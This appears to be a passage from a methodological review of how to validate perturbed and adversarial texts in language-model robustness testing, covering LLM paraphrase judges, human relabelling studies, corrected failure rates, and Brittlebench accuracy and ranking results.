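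*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) uses a judge with an adjustable threshold to filter paraphrases for training. Raising the threshold increases precision (the share of accepted pairs that are valid) but lowers recall (the share of valid pairs that are accepted). At the chosen setting, about 92% of the accepted pairs were equivalent. The paper mentions only two wrong acceptances, which suggests that this figure is based on only about 25 accepted pairs. The paper also counts a pair as equivalent if people rated it at least 0.8, which allows small differences in detail.

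Long documents may be harder to judge. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) proposes testing judges by placing small changes of meaning in documents, and warns that people often miss such changes too.

### How SPARTA's judge did

SPARTA, which searches SONAR's latent space for paraphrases of each query, first removes duplicates and any paraphrase that doesn't make the target model's mask worse. A judge then picks out the valid paraphrases, and SPARTA keeps the one that damages the mask most.

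Zinkovich and colleagues found three problems with using language models to judge paraphrases. Common definitions of a paraphrase were too broad for the judges to apply reliably. Judges often ignored changes in capital letters and final punctuation, which the researchers had decided should invalidate a paraphrase. Judges also accepted paraphrases that read like riddles. One replaced "the youngest person" with a long request to find whoever would come first if everyone lined up "in order of birth".

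They tried to fix these problems with a more detailed prompt and two filters. The prompt has ten examples and a scale from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts as valid. One filter rejects changes to capitals or final punctuation. The other rejects paraphrases with a cosine similarity below 0.825, computed with the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

To test the judges, they labelled 310 pairs of original and altered queries by hand.

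| Judge | Prompt | Filters | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | simple yes or no | none | 0.480 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3-32B | best of three | none | 0.530 | 0.946 |
| Qwen3-32B | best of three | both | 0.671 | 0.847 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | simple yes or no | both | 0.798 | 0.604 |

These figures fit a sample with 111 valid pairs. The simple prompt would then have accepted 223 pairs, of which 107 were valid. Qwen3 with the best prompt and both filters would have accepted 140, of which 94 were valid. Its precision of 0.671 means that about a third of the paraphrases it accepted were invalid. If the target model did badly on an invalid paraphrase, it may have been responding to a different request.

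Zinkovich and colleagues chose this setup because it had the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For a robustness test, Nemotron's higher precision might be worth the loss of some valid paraphrases. Nemotron would have accepted 84 pairs, of which 67 were valid.

Precision also depends on the texts the judge receives. Let $v$ be the share of candidates that are valid, $r$ the recall, and $q$ the share of invalid candidates that the judge wrongly accepts. Then

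$$\text{precision} = \frac{v\,r}{v\,r + (1-v)\,q}$$

In the hand-labelled sample, $v$ is 111/310 (36%) and $q$ is 46/199 (23%). The same judge would have a precision of 0.94 if 80% of the candidates were valid, but 0.29 if only 10% were.

The sample doesn't show which of these is closer to SPARTA's own output, because it mixes paraphrases from several methods. Of its 310 pairs, 210 had already received the top score from a judge. These are 60 deliberately long pairs, which the researchers added because of the riddles, and 150 short pairs, only 30 of which came from SPARTA. The recall is probably too high as well, because so many pairs had already received the top score and the sample leaves out any valid paraphrases that the judge had scored 1 or 2.

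Zinkovich and colleagues labelled the pairs themselves and used the same 310 to choose the prompt and the similarity threshold. Thresholds of 0.8 and 0.825 had equal F1 scores, so they chose 0.825 for its higher precision (0.671 against 0.655). A setup usually does somewhat worse on new data than on the data used to choose it. Results can also vary a lot between sets of new texts. Frias fitted a check combining cosine similarity with word overlap, then tried it on two other sets written separately from each other. Its balanced accuracy was 0.750 on one and 0.533 on the other.

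The last step of the protocol keeps the passing paraphrase that lowers the target model's score most, which probably favours paraphrases the judge passed by mistake. A paraphrase that describes the wrong object will often lower the score more than a faithful one, because the target model correctly marks that other object. The share of valid paraphrases could therefore be lower among the final results than among all those that passed.

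### A judge and a second measure

Tran used Llama 3.3 70B to judge whether the edits in IBM's *perturber* library preserved meaning. The model compared 313 pairs of original and edited texts, answering three times for each pair. Edits to formatting, padding and surface conventions such as quotation marks all scored 1.00, the maximum, while word-level edits scored 0.74.

The judge's scores averaged 0.67 across all the edits that Tran considers meaning-preserving. As a control, the judge also scored edits that deliberately change the content, for example by adding hidden instructions, and these averaged 0.15. The large gap shows that the judge doesn't simply approve every edit.

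But the judge makes mistakes, so an average of 0.67 doesn't mean that a third of the edits changed the meaning. Tran attributes some of the low scores to edits that a person can still read easily, such as look-alike letters, and the judge was probably wrong about those. The judge also rated the meaning as unchanged when an edit turned "What is the capital of France" into a question beginning "Why did the capital of France".

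A judge could also get a perfect score on edits that barely change anything, so Tran wanted a second measure to show how much the text had changed. Cosine similarity was a poor choice because it would mostly repeat the judge's verdicts, with which it had a rank correlation of 0.57. Edit distance was more independent of the verdicts, with a correlation of −0.37. The median distance ranged from 0.13 for character edits to 0.52 for rewrites by a language model, which shows that the judge was not approving near-identical texts in those groups.

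This is a good reason to report edit distance, but it doesn't make the judge's verdicts more reliable. Edit distance shows that the text changed, not that the meaning stayed the same. A correlation of −0.37 is also further from independence than Tran's "nearly orthogonal" suggests. The 313 pairs come from only six original texts, as Tran acknowledges, so the scores for individual kinds of edit are rough. The library has an edit that deletes stop words but keeps negations, but the 0.74 for word-level edits combines its result with those for typos, synonyms and split words.

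### Deletions and decoded vectors need different checks

A deletion keeps the remaining words in order, so it usually scores well on edit distance and cosine similarity whether or not the missing word mattered. If the original is "The hotel near the station was not clean", neither score is much use for telling the deletion of "not", which reverses the meaning, from a harmless deletion. Two-way entailment should reject the sentence without "not", but it should also reject "The hotel was not clean", which omits the location but is still a fair test of sentiment.

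For deletions, it would make more sense to require entailment only from the original to the shortened text. This accepts deletions that lose a detail and rejects those that reverse the meaning. It would still accept deleting "near the station" when the task is to find the hotel, so the tester also needs to check that the shortened text still contains the answer. A judge can do this if the tester gives it the task and asks for the correct answer to the shortened text, rather than whether the two texts mean the same thing.

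A decoded vector usually gives a fluent, complete sentence, which suits NLI models and judges better than a fragment. The sentence can also add or replace information, so it is not enough to check that the original entails it. A vague sentence such as "There was a hotel" would pass that check. Two-way entailment is a better test because it should accept "The hotel by the station was dirty" and reject both the vague sentence and one that puts the hotel near the airport.

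Cosine similarity is more useful for decoded vectors than for deletions, because it can detect sentences that differ greatly from the original, like the riddles in SPARTA's tests. It is less likely to detect that "station" has become "airport". The tester should also use a different embedding model from the one that produced the vector. SPARTA already keeps its search close to the original's SONAR vector, so a high SONAR similarity would partly reflect that constraint. Zinkovich and colleagues avoid this by using the Qwen3 embedding model for their filter.

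Frias recommends first trying any check on pairs of texts with known answers, including pairs with the same wording but different meanings and pairs with the same meaning but different wording. None of the four software test suites Frias examined contained a pair with similar wording and opposite meanings. Deleting words is an easy way to make pairs with known answers. Removing "not" from a plain statement gives a text that the check should reject, and removing "the" usually gives one that it should accept.

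## Checking labels with people and correcting the robustness score

Automatic checks make mistakes, so a tester still needs people to find out how many perturbed texts fit their original labels. Having people read a well-chosen sample of a hundred texts can be enough to correct the failure rate of a test with thousands of inputs.

### What to ask the raters

The most important task is for raters to label the perturbed text again, reading it on its own and following the same instructions as for any other text. They should not know the original label or the model's answer, because either could influence their choice. Someone who knows that "The film is hardly good" began as a positive review may look for a way to read it as positive. Mixing in some unperturbed texts also helps, because people disagree with a few of a dataset's labels even without edits.

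Raters can then compare the perturbed text with the original and say whether the two mean the same thing. They have to do this after the labelling, or different raters have to do it, because the original text reveals the original label. Raters can also judge the grammar or naturalness of the perturbed text.

In 2019, Jin and colleagues asked raters all three questions about TextFooler's synonym replacements, using 100 film reviews and 100 NLI pairs. The raters judged grammar and chose labels for original and altered texts in shuffled order. They also scored each altered text as similar to its original (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and these scores averaged 0.91 for reviews and 0.86 for NLI.

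The wording of the meaning question can make a large difference. The people Morris and colleagues asked barely agreed, on average, that TextFooler's reviews preserved the original meaning. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, had people rate individual word replacements and estimated from these ratings that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. Judging a whole text by its individual words can be a strict test. If half of all replacements are acceptable and a text contains five, only about 3% of texts have no bad replacement ($0.5^5$), yet many of the others may still be clearly positive or negative reviews.

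Grammar needs a separate question from the label because it is a poor guide to the label. "Movie bad" is ungrammatical but clearly negative. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) also separates validity from naturalness, meaning whether readers think a person wrote the text. Its 378 participants rated over 3,000 texts, including the output of nine attacks, and recognised 60.3% of the altered texts as the work of a computer. Naturalness matters more to an attacker who wants to go unnoticed than to a robustness tester.

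Testers should also report how far the raters agreed. For two raters, Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of texts on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 76% of texts and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.52. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement and works with any number of raters. A low value can mean that the raters were careless or that the edits left many texts without a clear label.

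### Same meaning or same label?

*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that can replace a word, delete it or leave it alone. A language model generates replacements that fit the context, and a beam search keeps the most damaging combinations. People who rated 100 of the results found that 7% kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense.

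The ratings come from a 2024 competition to fool classifiers that detect misinformation, which Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*. The organisers drew 100 successful attacks at random from each of six teams. All came from the fact-checking task, in which each input pairs a claim with passages from Wikipedia and the label says whether the passages support the claim. The target was a RoBERTa model that the organisers had trained on adversarial examples. (Fazla and colleagues say that this model was the target for 96% of their sample.)

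Raters saw both texts with the differences highlighted. One competitor and one organiser rated each pair, and a third person settled disagreements. Agreement between raters (kappa) was 0.52. In this table, the automatic score comes from BLEURT, a model trained to rate how similar two texts are in meaning.

| Team | Main type of edit | Attacks that succeeded | Automatic similarity | Meaning kept, according to people |
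|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINAI | look-alike characters | 50% | 0.89 | 99% |
| MMU_NLP | characters and words | 68% | 0.78 | 96% |
| TurQUaz | look-alike characters and split words | 100% | 0.75 | 62% |
| Palöri | replaced words | 100% | 0.68 | 14% |
| OpenFact | replaced words | 100% | 0.82 | 11% |
| TextTrojaners (BeamAttack) | replaced and deleted words | 100% | 0.84 | 7% |

BeamAttack had the second-highest automatic similarity and the lowest human rating. On the competition's main leaderboard, which used only automatic scores and covered all the tasks, OpenFact came first, BeamAttack second and SINAI last.

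The raters judged whether the meaning stayed the same, not whether the label did, so the 7% is not a validity rate. Their instructions gave a changed name, year or place as an example of a changed meaning. Suppose a claim says that a singer was born in 1990, and an attack changes the year to 1991. If the passage says 1985, the claim is false before and after the edit, so the label stays the same. If the passage says 1990, the edit makes a true claim false. Assuming that the nonsensical texts have no correct label, the share of BeamAttack's texts that kept their label could be anywhere from 7% to 70%.

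Fazla and colleagues suspect that deleted words caused many of the nonsensical texts, because the attack removes a word without adjusting the rest of the sentence. They attribute the changed meanings to the language model, which substitutes words that fit the context even if they are antonyms of the original words. Both explanations are plausible, but the published ratings don't separate texts with deletions from texts without them.

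### Asking for labels instead

In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked ten volunteers to label the sentiment of 50 altered reviews for each of five attack methods on each of two datasets. One of the methods, LBA, is a synonym attack for cases where the attacker sees only the target model's final answer and can run the model only a limited number of times. For LBA, the volunteers' labels matched the original labels 70.4% of the time on short film reviews and 90.6% on longer IMDB reviews. The other four methods scored 62.8% to 67.5% on the short reviews and 64.4% to 88.6% on IMDB.

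The longer IMDB reviews probably did better because they still contain plenty of evidence of the reviewer's opinion after LBA replaces some words. LBA replaced about 12% of the words in the short reviews, which is two or three words in an average review of 20. In the IMDB reviews it replaced about 4%, or roughly eight words out of 215.

Some of the mismatches would have occurred without the attack. Guo and colleagues also had GPT-4o label the short reviews, and it matched 91.5% of the labels before any edits. If people would do about as well, the edits account for about 21 of the 30 percentage points of disagreement, and the rest comes from reviews that were already hard to label before the edits. The sample is also small, and the ten answers about each review tend to be alike, so the margin of error for the 70.4% agreement could be as large as 13 percentage points.

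Some tests need more than one label for each text. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested process reward models, which score the steps of a worked solution to a maths problem. They restated steps, reordered them or added phrases such as "clearly". Three experts, who did not know the type of edit or the models' scores, labelled 500 altered solutions for whether the final answer was the same and, separately, whether the reasoning was still valid. Their agreement was high, with an alpha of 0.82.

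| Edit | Final answer kept | Reasoning still valid |
|---|---|---|
| Restated steps | 99.2% | 96.4% |
| Reordered steps | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| Confident phrases added | 99.8% | 98.9% |

The benchmark's labels depend only on the final answer, but the models are supposed to judge the reasoning. If reordering the steps breaks an argument without changing its answer, a model is right to lower the argument's score. Shihab and colleagues say they removed invalid solutions before computing their results. But the experts read only 500 solutions, so some invalid ones probably remain among the rest.

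These validity rates are much higher than BeamAttack's, partly because Shihab and colleagues applied fixed rules to the solutions. BeamAttack tries many edits and keeps those that change the classifier's answer, and changing the text's meaning is one of the easiest ways to do that.

### Filtering out invalid texts

Another option is to remove invalid texts before testing any models. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) did this in *Adversarial GLUE*, a benchmark built from 14 kinds of attack on five language tasks. Raters first had to label at least 85% of a set of ordinary practice examples correctly. Five of them then labelled each automatically generated text, which stayed in the benchmark only if at least four chose its original label.

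The paper reports that about 90% of the generated texts were invalid or ambiguous, but automatic filters rejected most of these before people read them. The filters first removed 60% to 80% of the texts because the edits changed too many words or because the text did not fool all three models used to build the benchmark, and neither fault makes a label wrong. People passed roughly a third to a half of the texts they read.

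Wang and colleagues also calculated an early kind of corrected score, the "curated attack success rate", which counts only successful attacks whose texts pass the filters. For TextFooler on film reviews, filtering lowered the rate from 95.4% to 9.0%. This corrects too much if the aim is to measure one model's failures, because the filters also remove valid texts that fool BERT but not RoBERTa.

### Correcting the failure rate

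A tester can correct the score without filtering every text. Suppose a model labels 1,000 texts correctly, and a perturbation then changes its answer on 300 of them. The raw failure rate is 30%. Raters relabel a random sample of 100 of these 300 texts and give 60 of them their original label. The corrected rate is

$$0.30 \times 0.60 = 0.18$$

or 18%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small sample. The standard error of the 60% is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 100} = 0.049$, so its 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%. Multiplying by 0.30 gives an interval of roughly 15% to 21% for the failure rate.

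Raters may also disagree on some texts. If they reach no clear verdict on 15 of the 40 texts that did not count as valid, the tester can report a failure rate of 18% to 22.5%, where the higher figure counts those 15 as valid.

This correction can change which results look worst. Under the run limit in Guo and colleagues' human study, LBA fooled BERT on 93.6% of short film reviews and 88.8% of IMDB reviews. Multiplying these rates by the volunteers' agreement gives about 66% and 80%, so BERT looks more vulnerable on the longer IMDB reviews. With 50 texts per dataset, the new order is uncertain, but the raw rate for short reviews is clearly too high.

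*DecisionRobust* (2026), a robustness benchmark for models that make decisions, reports both a raw success rate and a "label-consistent" one, which counts only changed predictions that pass a label check. Many of the changed predictions counted in the raw rate do not pass.

### Which texts the raters should read

To correct the failure rate, the sample has to come from the texts on which the model changed its answer. Suppose that raters in the example also read some of the other 700 texts and find that 90% of them kept their label. If every text still has a clear label, scaling up both samples gives these totals:

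| | Model kept its answer | Model changed its answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label stayed the same | 630 | 180 | 810 |
| Correct label changed | 70 | 120 | 190 |

Overall, 81% of the texts kept their label. If the tester had sampled from all 1,000 texts and multiplied the raw failure rate by 81%, the result would have been 24% instead of 18%. Label changes are more common among texts where the model changed its answer, because a good model changes its answer when the correct answer changes.

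For *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025), researchers read 381 problems from the full set of 38,692 perturbed programming problems. This sample is large enough to estimate how often the edits preserve meaning overall, to within five percentage points, but it can't be used to correct a model's failure rate. It is also too small to compare the 34 perturbation methods, since it contains only about 11 problems for each.

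Each target model also needs its own sample. The 2018 pilot study of latent-space search suggested that when a stronger model changes its answer, the new answer is more likely to be correct, so using one validity rate for every model would penalise the stronger ones.

A sample of changed answers can't reveal undersensitivity, though. For 70 of the 190 texts in the table whose correct label changed (37%), the model kept its old answer. These texts pass a test that counts only changed answers as failures, although the model is wrong on all of them. The tester can find them only by also relabelling texts on which the model's answer stayed the same.

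Those 190 texts also make the 18% understate the model's failure rate, because they are in the total but can't count as failures. Among the 810 texts that kept their label, the model failed on 180, or 22%. The 18% is still the right figure for how often the procedure exposes a real failure.

### Net and gross change

Even if every label is valid, a model's accuracy can hide many changed answers. Let $b$ be the number of answers that a perturbation breaks, from right to wrong, and $r$ the number it repairs, from wrong to right. For $N$ questions,

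$$\text{net change} = \frac{r - b}{N}, \qquad \text{gross change} = \frac{r + b}{N}$$

Accuracy shows only the net change in correct answers, so it barely moved in Tran's test with easily confused words, even though around fifty of each model's answers changed. Tran's printed examples come from ARC-Challenge, whose test set has 1,172 school science questions. On a test of that size, if 27 answers went from right to wrong and 23 from wrong to right, accuracy would fall by only 0.3 points, but 4.3% of the answers would have changed.

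Repaired answers don't offset broken ones in a robustness test. A wrong word gives the model no new information about the science, so a repair mostly shows that the model's original answer was fragile. A small net loss can also be due to chance. If breaks and repairs were equally likely, fifty changed answers would often include ten more of one than the other, and differences of up to about 14 would fall within the usual 95% range ($1.96\sqrt{50}$).

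Some answers change without any perturbation because many models generate words partly at random. In the tests for *DecisionRobust*, identical requests sometimes led to different decisions, though less often than the attacks did. A tester can measure the effect of this randomness by running each original input twice and reporting how many answers change.

### Accuracy and ranking in Brittlebench

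Romanou and colleagues extend the idea of gross change to many versions of each question. For question $i$, let $p_i$ be the share of versions that the model answers correctly, and let $\bar{p}$ be the average of these shares. On a single benchmark, their brittleness score is equivalent to

$$\frac{\text{average of } p_i(1 - p_i)}{\bar{p}(1 - \bar{p})}$$

Two models can both have an accuracy of 80% but very different scores. If one gets the same 80% of questions right in every version, every $p_i$ is 0 or 1 and its score is 0. If the other gets every question right in 80% of its versions, its score is 1. The scores were around one half for most of the open-weight models tested, and over a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. These scores are upper limits, because the team ran each version only once and so could not separate the effect of the wording from random variation between runs.

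The next table gives average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks. One edit deletes stop words, and the other puts five quotation marks before and after the prompt.

| Model | Original | Stop words deleted | Quotation marks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 74.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 74.0% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 76.5% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 72.6% | 62.0% |
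| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 68.9% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 58.3% | 54.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 37.3% | 21.9% |

The paper's headline figure, a fall of up to about 21%, matches the last row, where quotation marks made Llama 3.1 8B lose about half its correct answers. Deleting stop words hurt that model less but lowered accuracy for all eight models, by 4.6 to 8.3 points. Asking Claude to reason step by step only slightly reduced its average loss across the three most damaging word-level edits, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

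These are net losses, and nobody has corrected them for invalid questions. GPT-5 labeled 99.8% of the edited questions as still valid, rejecting 5 of 2,400. Three experts judged 840 pairs, 35 for each of four word-level edits on each benchmark, with an alpha of 0.83. GPT-5's labels matched theirs on 94% of pairs. If those pairs were typical, GPT-5 rejected almost none of them, so most of the disagreements must be questions that the experts rejected and GPT-5 accepted.

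By that reasoning, the experts may have found about 6% of the questions invalid. In the worst case, those questions could account for six points of lost accuracy, more than Claude lost when stop words were missing. The true effect is probably smaller, since a model can often still choose the right option and the experts may have objected mainly to other edits. Still, Romanou and colleagues note that removing "of" or "to" sometimes made the relation between two quantities ambiguous.

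They also ranked the six open-weight models on each benchmark before and after each edit. A single edit changed the ranking in 63% of cases. Many of these changes may be minor, because even one swap between neighbouring models counts as a change, and it leaves a rank correlation of 0.94 between the old and new orders. Deleting stop words leaves the average order in the table unchanged.

Padding the prompt with quotation marks or blank lines had a larger effect, with average rank correlations of only 0.63 to 0.67 when the prompt contained no worked examples. With quotation marks, Qwen3 8B fell from almost three points ahead of Qwen3 4B to more than six points behind. Invalid questions can't explain this reversal, because the padding leaves every word of the question in place.
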